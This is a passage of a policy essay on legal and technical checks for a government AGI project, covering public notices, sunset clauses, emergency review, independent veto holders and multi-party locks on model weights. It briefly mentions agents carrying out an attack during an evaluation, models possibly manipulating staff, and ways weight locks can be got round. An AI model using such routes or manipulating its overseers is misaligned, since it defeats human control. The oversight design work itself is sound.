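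A member's own chamber can still punish her for publishing classified information. Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) explains that House members must swear not to disclose classified information without the House's authority, and that the House Ethics Committee can investigate some breaches. Senators take no such oath, but they risk censure, removal from the committee or expulsion. The Speech or Debate Clause would not protect a member of a board in the executive branch. An inspector employed by Congress might have the same protection as Senator Gravel's aide while helping with a hearing, but probably not if she published something herself.

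### A public notice with no technical content

Even an improved rule for full reports would leave time for argument while the project continued. An AGI oversight body also needs a small right to publish that nobody can suspend. Suppose that every Friday at noon it answers three questions in public:

- Has the project refused us access that the law guarantees?
- Have we voted against a step that the project proposed?
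- Is one of the project's certificates overdue?

Each answer is yes or no. The form does not name a system, describe a capability or give a reason. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share far more, including what their models can do and how they use computing power. But the public would still learn from the form if the oversight had broken down or the overseers disagreed with the project, without waiting for anyone to review a document.

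Members should sign the form individually, so that a chairman cannot answer for everyone. The form should appear on a website run by the legislature, because a body that relied on the project's network could lose its connection when it needed to publish. Reporters would notice a missing form, just as recipients would notice a missing certificate. If the law lets the project override a vote against a step, it should also require the project to wait until the next form is published before taking that step.

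The statute should state that the three answers are not classified and that publishing them is an authorized disclosure. Pre-publication review and the Espionage Act would then not apply to them. A President might object that only he can decide what is secret. The Congressional Research Service's 2023 report quotes George W. Bush and Trump making that claim when they signed laws touching on classified information. The Supreme Court has not settled the point, but in *EPA v. Mink* (1973) it suggested that Congress could set its own classification procedures, subject to executive privilege. That supports the statute but doesn't guarantee that courts would uphold it.

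A copy of the form should therefore go at the same time to legislators from both parties, any of whom could read it on the floor. If a court suspended the statute, the Speech or Debate Clause would still protect the legislator who read the form, but it might not protect the person who supplied it.

The best evidence that a notice like this can work is Atkinson's short notice of the whistleblower complaint in 2019, after which the White House released the complaint. But journalists had meanwhile found out that the complaint concerned Ukraine, which added greatly to the pressure. A bare notice about an AGI project would probably achieve less if nobody could find out more, but it would at least give Congress a specific question to ask at a hearing.

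### Whether the notice would help a rival

Officials could object that even three yes-or-no answers tell a foreign rival something. Congress debated a similar objection for decades over publishing the total intelligence budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*, opponents warned that yearly changes would reveal new programmes or cutbacks, and doubted that officials could publish a total without having to explain it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Whether Disclosure of Funds for the Intelligence Activities of the United States* (1977) records the committee's 9–8 vote to recommend publishing the total. Congress made this a legal duty in 2007. The provision, quoted by the National Coalition for History, gave the Director of National Intelligence 30 days after each fiscal year to publish the figure. The government has published totals every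 year since without having to publish the breakdown.

This precedent is reassuring about two of the three answers. A rival that learns that an inspector could not enter a building, or that a certificate is late, learns almost nothing about the technology. The vote is more revealing because a vote against a step suggests that something has just happened, whereas a budget total changes slowly. A rival that was also watching the project's electricity use might guess that a large training run had produced something alarming and speed up its own work in response.

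A drafter can reduce that risk by requiring the board to vote on many kinds of steps, such as a new training run, wider use inside the project or a transfer to the armed forces. The form would not say which step the board had opposed, so a rival would have to guess unless it had a spy inside the project, in which case it would already know far more. The remaining risk is worth accepting, because otherwise a government could override its own safety board without voters ever knowing. The argument is weaker if the project's existence is secret, since the first form would reveal it. This problem would not arise if a public statute had already named the project.

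### Whether members would use it for party ends

The other main objection is that members would publish to hurt the other party. The Nunes memo partly supports this objection. Worthy News' *House Intelligence Committee votes to release controversial GOP surveillance memo* reports that the Republican majority voted to publish its memo while letting only members of the House read the Democrats' reply. The majority reversed this decision a week later, but the public had already read one side's selection from secret files and could not check what it left out.

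The three answers leave a member much less room to be selective. The form contains no quotations, so a member can't use it to quote misleadingly, and each answer can be checked. The board's minutes show how it voted, and several people outside the project know whether a certificate arrived. A vote against a step requires a majority, so one partisan could not produce that notice alone. A fixed weekly schedule would also stop members from holding a notice back until the last days of an election campaign.

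The question about access is easier to abuse. A member could demand something absurd, wait for the project to refuse, and then answer yes. The question should therefore cover only refusals of access that the statute specifically guarantees, and the panel of judges should rule on disputed cases within days. The body would have to print the ruling on its next form. Members who knowingly gave a false answer should face a penalty.

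Some members would still leak, whatever the law allowed. But strict control of publication doesn't reliably prevent leaks either. In January 1976 the House voted to block the Pike committee's final report until the President had cleared it, and within weeks the *Village Voice* had printed large parts of it. A notice would give a worried member a lawful option to try before calling a newspaper, and unlike a leaked report, it would contain no secrets.

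## Setting expiry dates and rules for urgent decisions

A public warning that an AGI project has shut out its inspectors may change nothing if the government can carry on until somebody stops it. With an expiry date, the government has to win a vote to continue. Drafters can attach an expiry date, or sunset clause, to an emergency power, to the project's authority and funding, or to the oversight body.

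The emergency power most needs an expiry date. If a President may skip the board's approval during an emergency, that permission should end on a fixed date whether or not the emergency does. An expiry date for the whole project is a cruder tool. It forces Congress to review the project every year or two, but a lapse could also stop the pay of the people who guard the weights, so the statute should let security work continue while training stops. A project that began under existing laws may have no authority of its own to expire, so Congress would have to rely on time limits on its funding instead. The Constitution already limits army funding to two years at a time.

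An expiry date for the oversight body weakens oversight, because the body's opponents can close it by doing nothing. In October 2006 President George W. Bush signed a defence bill with a clause that would have shut down the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction a year later. The office had exposed waste by American contractors. Congress extended its life that December, after newspapers reported the clause. An AGI oversight body should be reviewed on a schedule but have no end date, at least until the project has destroyed or handed over its last copy of the weights.

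### The National Emergencies Act

Legislatures often fail to act because of recesses, party loyalty or fear of blame. A power with an expiry date lapses if the legislature does nothing, while one that the legislature must vote to terminate continues. According to Just Security, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by simple majorities in both chambers, without the President's signature. *INS v. Chadha* made that procedure unconstitutional, and The Hill reports that Congress replaced it in 1985 with a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

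In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency so that he could spend more on a border wall than Congress had approved. Manne and Weinberger's *Trust the Process* reports that the House voted 245–182 to end the emergency and the Senate agreed by 59–41. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. Causes' *Congress Moves to End Trump's Border Emergency Declaration, Prompting Another Veto Fight* gives the House vote to override him as 248–181, which was 38 votes short of the required two-thirds, so the emergency continued.

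An emergency declared under the National Emergencies Act ends on its anniversary, but the President can extend it by publishing a notice, according to the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end the emergency, but the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2020) says that both chambers treat this as allowing a vote, not requiring one. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* counted more than 40 emergencies in force, the oldest from 1979, and only one that Congress had effectively ended, the COVID-19 emergency. President Biden signed that resolution after first opposing it, according to a House speech on govinfo.

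In 2025 the House also suspended its members' right to force a vote on ending some emergencies. A committee normally has 15 calendar days to deal with a resolution ending an emergency, after which any member can try to bring it to the floor. Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) reports that in March Republicans added a line to an unrelated procedural measure so that the rest of the session's days would not count for three of Trump's tariff emergencies, which meant the 15 days could never run out. In April the House did the same for another tariff emergency, covering 9 April to 30 September, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Congress Should Not Redefine Calendar Day to Avoid Tariff Vote*. The Senate voted to end the tariffs on Canada, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that the House's rule kept the resolution from advancing. The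 suspension lasted until February 2026, when some Republicans refused to extend it again (Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026)).

A chamber of Congress can change its own procedures by a simple majority, so a deadline that requires it to vote is unreliable. But it cannot extend an expired power by redefining what counts as a day, because an extension requires a new law. A sunset also complies with *Chadha*, because the end date is already in a statute that a President signed or Congress passed over his veto.

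Some legislators want all national emergencies to expire unless Congress approves them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* describes an earlier bill that would have set the limit at 30 days. A version from June 2026, the Office of Rep. Roy's *Article One Act* (2026), keeps the 30-day limit, counted in calendar days from the proclamation. An AGI statute should have the same default without waiting for a general reform.

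### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702, the foreign surveillance power that the privacy board's staff endorsed in April 2026, shows what an expiry date can achieve and how a drafter can weaken one. Congress has always given the power an expiry date, as NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026) notes, and critics have used the renewals to bargain. The 2024 renewal included more than 50 reforms, according to a supporter's count in the House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* (2026). The renewal wrote the FBI's internal rules for searching Americans' data into law. Such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to FBI figures cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Some of that fall probably came from changes the FBI had already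 made, but the approaching deadline gave it a strong reason to make them.

The 2024 law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Trump asked for an 18-month extension without changes, and Congress twice postponed the expiry while members argued over requiring a warrant. On 29 April the House voted 235–191 for a renewal to 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. By then Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting Director of National Intelligence, and Democrats would not renew the power under him. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198–218 (IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*), and Section 702 lapsed the next day.

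Collection continued anyway because a transition clause keeps any existing order or directive in force until its own expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme for a year at a time, and it had done so in March. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that this approval expires on 17 March 2027. The government therefore kept the power for 278 days after it had supposedly ended. Intelligence committee members worried that companies might stop cooperating, but Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially.

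The transition clause sensibly guarded against an abrupt stop, which could cut off the agencies' intelligence in the middle of an investigation, but it also reduced the pressure to reach an agreement. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* quotes a civil liberties advocate who pointed out that House members would not have left for a week's recess if they had believed the danger was real.

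The same clause in an AGI statute could be much more harmful. If the board approved a year-long training programme one month before the project's authority expired, the project could train new models for eleven months without authority from Congress. The statute should end every approval when the authority behind it expires, and require any run in progress to stop at its next checkpoint. The project could keep the saved model under guard and resume training if Congress renewed its authority, so a lapse would delay the project without losing the work already done.

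Members of Congress also have to know what they are renewing. The March ruling approved another year of collection but reportedly found that FBI search filters let analysts access Americans' communications without the required records. If so, the FBI's published totals may be too low. The government had to release the ruling or a summary by 13 September but had released neither by late October. An AGI statute could bar renewal until the inspectorate in Congress has reported on the previous period. A later Congress could repeal that condition, but it would have to do so openly.

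Supporters of Section 702 have since tried to renew it through the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, says they want to act before the new Democratic majority, which would probably reform the programme, takes office. Senator Mark Warner thinks renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill, but Banner and Backbone notes he did not say which one. More than 25 civil society groups object that legislators would have no separate vote on warrants. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November. The groups' objection would be stronger for an AGI project, because a legislator could oppose renewing it only by voting against the whole defence budget. Congress should require a separate vote, though each chamber could still waive that rule.

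A President might also claim that he never needed the expired law. A week before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to prepare an executive order to fill any gap. An expiry clause for an AGI project should therefore both withdraw permission for the activity and prohibit it after the expiry date. In *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, Justice Jackson reasoned that presidential power is weakest when the President acts against the will of Congress.

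### Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) combines an expiry date with compulsory votes. The cabinet can declare a public order emergency at once, but the declaration expires after 30 days unless the cabinet continues it. Under Part VI, ministers have seven sitting days to ask both Houses to confirm the declaration. Debate begins on the next sitting day and must continue without interruption until the vote, and either House can end the emergency by voting no. If Parliament is in recess, it must meet within seven days. Later, ten senators or twenty members of the House of Commons can force a vote on ending the emergency.

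The Act also provides for secret orders, the closest match to an AGI project. An order that the cabinet exempts from publication goes within two days to a committee that includes every recognised party in the Commons. Its members swear an oath of secrecy, meet in private, and can revoke or amend the order within 30 days. An American committee could not have that power after *Chadha*, but it could receive the orders and start the process of ending them. Another provision, which needs no adaptation, forbids the cabinet to alter the Act itself by emergency order, so a government cannot use its emergency powers to suspend the rules that limit them.

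Canada has used the Act once. The government declared an emergency on 14 February 2022 over protests that had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings, and it ordered banks to freeze some protesters' accounts. According to openparliament.ca, it tabled its motion for confirmation two days later. The Commons approved the motion on 21 February, and the government ended the emergency on 23 February, while the Senate was still debating. The government may have acted sooner because it might have lost the Senate vote, but police had also cleared the streets by then.

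Whether the emergency was genuine is still in dispute. The Act required a public inquiry to report within 360 days of the emergency's end, and the inquiry's commissioner, Paul Rouleau, concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold (Western Standard's *Ottawa appeals Emergencies Act decision to Supreme Court of Canada*). Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court disagreed in January 2024. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) upheld his ruling on 16 January 2026. It found that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed or that ordinary laws could not deal with it. On 22 October the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal and cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups (Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa's Emergencies Act appeal*).

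The emergency lasted nine days, but the first court ruling on it came almost two years later. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) also notes that judges have traditionally deferred to governments on emergencies. The 30-day limit and the votes would have applied even if every judge had sided with the government, and neither required proof that the emergency was real. They are therefore better suited than court review to an AGI project, where the facts might stay secret for years.

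The weakness of the Canadian rules is that a government with a loyal majority in both Houses can renew an emergency every 30 days without limit.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed letting the executive act alone for a week or so. After that, the state of emergency would end unless legislators renewed it about every two months, and each renewal would need a larger majority until the requirement reached 80%.

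| Period of emergency | Vote needed | Senate, if all 100 vote | House, if all 435 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or so | None | – | – |
| Next two months | Majority | 51 | 218 |
| Next two months | 60% | 60 | 261 |
| Next two months | 70% | 70 | 305 |
| Every later two months | 80% | 80 | 348 |

Ackerman reasoned that a government deserves trust just after an attack, when nobody knows how serious the danger is, and less as time passes. By the third renewal, the government would usually need votes from the opposition, which could demand information or limits in return. South Africa's constitution already has a milder version, requiring a simple majority for the first extension of an emergency and 60% for later ones.

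Other constitutional lawyers quickly attacked the proposal. David Cole thought that Ackerman trusted legislators too much and courts too little, particularly when an unpopular minority suffers. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge objected to having separate rules for emergencies at all, because they might make it easier to set aside ordinary constitutional limits. The Patriot Act of October 2001, which expanded surveillance powers, lends some support to Cole's doubt about legislators. It passed the House by 357–66 and the Senate by 98–1, so it would have met even the 80% requirement. Ackerman could fairly reply that he intended the larger majorities for votes in the months after the panic.

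Twenty-one senators could end a power while the country still needed it, either out of conviction or to extract a favour. A President facing a real attack would be tempted to ignore them. This is a serious problem if the power is the only defence available. It matters less for an AGI project if the vote ends only the permission to skip safety approvals, because the project could continue under its normal rules.

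A President could also avoid the larger majorities by ending one emergency and declaring another, which would return the requirement to 51 votes. The statute should treat a new declaration based on substantially the same facts as a continuation of the old one. A friendly Congress would be harder to guard against, because it could replace the statute through ordinary legislation that the President would be happy to sign. Only a constitutional amendment would prevent that, so in the United States the rising majorities would mainly make the change conspicuous.

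### Acting first and asking afterwards

An expiry date limits how long a declared emergency lasts, but some decisions cannot wait even for a board willing to meet at night. The usual solution is after-the-fact review, which lets an urgent act go ahead but requires approval within a fixed time afterward.

In the United States, the Attorney General can authorize emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has approved it. The Attorney General must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop and the government generally cannot use what it has learned, except to prevent death or serious injury. Congress set the deadline at 24 hours in 1978, then extended it to 72 hours after the September 2001 attacks and to seven days in 2008.

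British ministers can issue an urgent surveillance warrant without a judicial commissioner's prior approval. The commissioner must decide by the end of the third working day after the day of issue, and refusal cancels the warrant. The commissioner can also order officials to destroy what they have collected. Because weekends and public holidays don't count, a warrant issued on the Thursday before Easter can run without approval until the end of the following Thursday.

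Officials use such procedures more when they feel threatened. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate in 2003 that he had approved more than 170 emergency authorizations in 2002, more than three times the total for the court's first 23 years. By the end of 2012 the court had turned down only 11 of more than 33,900 applications, urgent and ordinary combined. Those figures understate its influence, because judges often demand changes before approving an application. Judge Reggie Walton, who then led the court, told senators that about a quarter of the applications over three months in 2013 had changed substantially during review. Even so, a judge deciding whether to halt an operation that is already producing intelligence is under pressure to let it continue.

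After-the-fact review is tolerable for surveillance because a judge can undo much of the harm by ordering the agency to stop listening and destroy the recordings, even though this does not restore the target's privacy. The release of an AI model's weights cannot be undone, because nobody can recall the copies. If the armed forces have connected a model to their networks, it may have changed other systems before the review begins, and finding every change could take longer than the review.

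Training is somewhere in between. The project can reverse it by pausing the run and deleting the model, if no copy has left the site and the model has had no way to act outside it. But an agent that learns by using tools can do damage before anyone has approved its release, and OpenAI's agents carried out their July attack during an evaluation. The engineers also keep what they have learned about making the weights, even after the model is deleted.

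The statute should therefore sort urgent steps by whether the project can reverse them. The project could immediately disconnect a model, move weights after a suspected theft or use an already approved model to defend a network, as long as it notified the board within the hour. Any such step would have to end after 72 clock hours unless the board approved it. Releasing weights, giving a model control of weapons and starting a run above the approved size should always require prior consent from board members who are on call day and night. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already has a duty judge each week. Some emergencies would still move too fast for a telephone call, so the project also needs defences that the board has approved in advance.

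### What a delay costs

The project will object that a rival gains ground during every review. How much ground depends on the pace of AI progress, which researchers often measure by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that this length has been doubling roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires an 80% success rate. For METR's usual measure, which requires 50%, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a faster doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

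If the length doubles every 120 days, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/120) in d days.

| Delay | A rule with that period | Growth, doubling every 120 days | Growth, doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Application after US emergency surveillance | 1.04 times | 1.06 times |
| 60 days | One of Ackerman's renewals | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 180 days | Renewed explanation for limiting notice of a covert action | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |

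A week's review therefore shortens a project's lead very little. If a project with a 90-day lead stopped completely for seven days while its rival kept working at the same pace, it would still be 83 days ahead. An official who says that the country cannot wait a week should have to show that the rival is only days behind or that an attack is under way. The objection is much stronger against a six-month pause, which could put the project behind its rival.

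These figures are rough. METR's tasks are mostly in software and related technical work, and they are tidier than most real jobs. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by spring 2026. The tests therefore cannot show whether the newest models are still following the trend. Doubling the length of task a model can complete also does not make it twice as dangerous, since one new ability could matter more than months of steady growth.

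The same arithmetic is a reason for overseers to keep approvals short. Under Ackerman's timetable, the first 80% vote would come after about 187 days, when AI could be handling tasks nearly three times as long as at the start. Renewing an AGI emergency every 30 days would bring that vote forward to day 97, when the tasks would be about 1.75 times as long. Even 30 days may be too long if progress is sudden, so each approval should also expire if the project crosses the next compute or capability threshold before then.

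## Requiring several independent holders to consent

A short approval period is useful only if the people who renew the approval are free to refuse. If one official grants every approval, a President has to persuade or replace only that official. A drafter can instead divide the power among several veto holders, meaning people or bodies that can each block a given step of the project by refusing consent.

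A veto holder can have either a power to object, where the project may go ahead unless the holder says no by a deadline, or a right of consent, where the project must wait until the holder says yes. The difference matters most when something has gone wrong, such as a seat being empty or a holder not being informed. A consent rule then stops the project, as the loss of a quorum would, while a power to object lets it go ahead once the deadline passes.

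A consent rule covers only the steps its drafter thought to list. A good design therefore also allows objections to everything else, so that an engineer who sees something alarming during an approved run has a way to stop it.

### Checkpoints and pauses

Hastings-Woodhouse would require the board's consent at four points in the development of each model:

1. **Before pre-training**, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.
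2. **After pre-training**, before the shorter stage that adapts the model to particular tasks and adds safety features.
3. **Before internal deployment**, when the project's own staff start using the model. The board could approve some uses and refuse others.
4. **Before wider permissions**, such as access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical team would present its safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the fraction, but on a board of five, two-thirds and three-quarters would both require four votes. She suggests simple majorities for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new testing method.

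Hastings-Woodhouse takes her standard from nuclear power, where a designer must show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. She accepts that full safety cases for systems much more capable than today's are not yet possible, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause. A leader in a hurry would call this a disguised ban. Congress should settle that argument before it passes the statute, because a board under pressure might otherwise quietly lower the standard.

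The fourth checkpoint is the easiest to avoid, because the project could grant a model permissions in steps too small to need a vote. The statute should therefore compare the model's total permissions with those the board last approved.

The checkpoints also leave long gaps, since pre-training can take months. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes covering them with a pause that any member of the technical staff can start. That person would tell a designated contact, who would stop the run without asking anyone else. Senior staff would take turns as the contact and would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A written justification would go to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams within the hour. If the threat seemed credible, it would reach the board and a senior executive official within several more hours, and the board would make the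 final decision. Toyota has a similar rule in its factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line.

The plan's single contact gives a manager only one person to intimidate, so the board should appoint a second. The plan also requires senior approval to extend a pause, so the run might restart if nobody senior answers. It would be safer to keep the run paused until a named senior official orders a restart in writing. Once a pause has reached the board, Hastings-Woodhouse would require a new safety case to resume training, and suggests a supermajority for that vote too. Two members of a five-member board could then keep the run stopped.

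### Spreading consent beyond the board

One person or institution usually appoints all the members of a board, and they read the same briefings. Davidson and colleagues would therefore spread authority much further. Within the project, they want employees to keep their influence even after AI could replace them. They want legislative committees and courts to oversee a centralized project, and suggest that the most serious decisions could require approval from several senior officials or from the legislature itself. They also want contracts between AI companies and the government to let each side veto particularly dangerous projects or uses, and consider these contracts especially promising because they are relatively easy to adopt. Finally, Davidson and colleagues would give other countries a share of the decisions, which raises separate problems.

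Under American law, after *Chadha* and *Bowsher*, neither a committee nor an agency of Congress can hold a binding veto over the executive. Congress could instead forbid a listed step, such as giving a model control of weapons, until it passes a law allowing that step. This would be slow, so it suits rare and irreversible decisions. Many of the remaining candidates sit in the executive branch, so three of five seemingly independent American veto holders might work for the President.

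### Five holders and one order

Suppose a President wants to take an unsafe step, and each of five holders gives way under pressure with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If all five must consent, the rule fails only when all five give way, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32 (about 3%). If four consents are enough, the rule also fails in the five cases where exactly one holder resists, which raises the probability to 6 in 32 (about 19%).

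Now suppose a single order can sway all five holders at once, perhaps because they all fear dismissal or all believe the same false intelligence report. The order works with probability 0.4, and otherwise each holder still gives way independently half the time. A unanimity rule then fails with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/32, or about 42%.

Holders can also wrongly refuse a sound step. If each does so 5% of the time, independently, requiring all five holders to consent blocks the step 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Requiring only four of the five blocks it about 2% of the time, because at least two holders must refuse.

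| Rule | Unsafe step passes, holders independent | Unsafe step passes, one order can sway everyone | Sound step blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two holders | 25% | 55% | 10% |
| Four of five | 19% | 51% | 2% |
| All of five | 3% | 42% | 23% |
| All of ten | 0.1% | 40% | 40% |

If every holder must consent but one order can sway them all, going from five to ten holders lowers the failure rate only from 42% to 40%, and it blocks many more steps that are sound. Keeping five holders but cutting the order's chance of success from 40% to 10% lowers the failure rate to 13%. Two independent holders have a failure rate of 25%, lower than the rate for ten who answer to the same person.

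The probabilities are invented, and real holders would not be equally brave. But the failure rate can never fall below the chance that every holder gives in to the same order, so the holders' independence matters more than how many there are. They need different appointers, employers and evidence. Five people who read the same flawed safety case may all approve it in good faith, so at least one holder should run its own tests.

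### South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

South Korea's brief period of martial law is an example of independent holders resisting an order. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television and accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the state. A military decree then banned political activity, including that of the Assembly. Police blocked the Assembly's gates and special forces arrived by helicopter. Some soldiers broke windows to enter the building while staff barricaded the doors with furniture.

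The Assembly has 300 members, and 190 of them reached the chamber, some by climbing the fence. At about 1 a.m. all 190, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to demand an end to martial law. South Korea's constitution requires the president to comply when a majority of all members makes that demand. Yoon complied at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after his declaration.

This worked partly because of the constitution's wording. One vote in one chamber was enough, and the president could not veto it, whereas an American president can veto Congress's attempt to end an emergency. The soldiers' conduct mattered at least as much. Forethought notes that various commanders refused orders, and thinks this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him to have the lawmakers dragged out, which Yoon denied. The troops did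 not drag them out. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police. Legislators, officers and the crowd outside had different superiors and different things to lose, and they could all watch events live.

Yoon's ministers might have stopped him beforehand but did not. The constitution required the cabinet to deliberate on the declaration, but Yoon did not need its consent. Several ministers objected, and the Constitutional Court found that the brief meeting had not been a real deliberation.

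The Assembly came fairly close to failing, because it needed 151 votes and would have fallen short if 40 fewer members had got in. A statute that relies on a vote should let legislators hold it elsewhere if they are shut out of their building. Yoon also had to act in public and depend on hundreds of soldiers. A secret AGI project would draw no crowd, and it might use AI instead of people who could refuse an order.

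### Anthropic and the US defense department

In 2026 Anthropic tried to act as a veto holder against the Defense Department. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. The usage policy for the department's work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI would make possible.

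On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave them three days to agree, or he would label the company a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

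One order quickly affected many bodies that look separate on an organization chart. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse treats as a model for her board, refused a request to authorize a Claude model. The Treasury, the State Department, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission also moved to drop Anthropic's products. Cancelling software is far less serious than approving a dangerous training run, so these decisions do not prove that the agencies would give way on safety.

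Anthropic's veto was weak even before the government retaliated. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic might never have found out if officials had broken them, because it could not read the department's prompts. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. It could refuse to supply a model, but the department had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute.

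The courts have split over the punishment. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though she accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by 2–1. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the two cases involved different statutes. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case also covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The Washington majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was such manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that they had "no reason to doubt"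 the company's noble intentions, but that its motives did not matter.

The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, although the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

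An emergency claim also helped the government while the case was pending. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Clearinghouse, the court gave more weight to the department's control over its AI supply "during an active military conflict" than to the financial harm to one company.

Anthropic withheld its consent despite serious consequences, but it could not stop the department from seeking the same uses elsewhere. The department's complaint also had some merit, because voters cannot dismiss a company's directors and a commander cannot wait for a telephone call mid-operation. A senior official said Anthropic had suggested handling exceptions to its limits through such a call, though Lin found no evidence that it had sought any other control over operations. For an AGI project, Congress should write the limits into statute and legally require the company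 to refuse uses that violate them, so that the veto does not depend on a private firm's preferences.

Under the appeals court's reasoning, the government may treat a limit that a company trains into its model as manipulation, but the company cannot enforce a limit that exists only in a contract. An AGI statute should therefore state that the safeguards it requires do not count as a supply chain risk. The only supplier to a centralized project would have more bargaining power than Anthropic had, but the government would also have more reason to compel it.

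### Locks that need several keys

Engineers can set up the project's computers to block anyone from copying the weights or starting a large training run until several people have approved from separate accounts. This is called multi-party authorization. Davidson and colleagues suggest it for access to models without guardrails. They also suggest having different teams control different stages of development, and requiring more approvals for projects that use more computing power.

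The holders can also split the key that unlocks the weights. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to divide a key into five shares so that any four rebuild it, while someone with only three learns nothing about it. Each holder has one share, which is a point on a cubic curve. The key is the curve's height at zero, and it takes four points to determine the curve.

However, whoever rebuilds the key can keep a copy and would not need the holders again. It would be better for each holder to digitally sign a description of the job, including its size and end date. The chips would run the job only if the description had four valid signatures. Hastings-Woodhouse wants research into chips with built-in regulatory controls, but today's chips may not be able to enforce such a rule against their owner.

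The keys have to belong to separate institutions. Two officers in an American missile launch centre must act together, but both must obey a valid order from the President, so the rule protects against a rogue officer but not a bad order. An AGI project that gave all five keys to its own managers would have the same weakness.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. If every holder kept a copy of the fingerprint, any of them could check that the model in use was the one they had approved.

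Technical locks cannot reliably stop someone who controls the building. The weights must be unlocked for the model to run, so a person with enough time beside the machines may be able to copy them from the machines' memory. The project's director could replace the chips, rewrite the software that checks signatures or move the work to a second site. If the guards obeyed the director, they could also turn away the other holders' staff. The locks mainly slow a breach, increase the number of accomplices it requires and make it leave more evidence.

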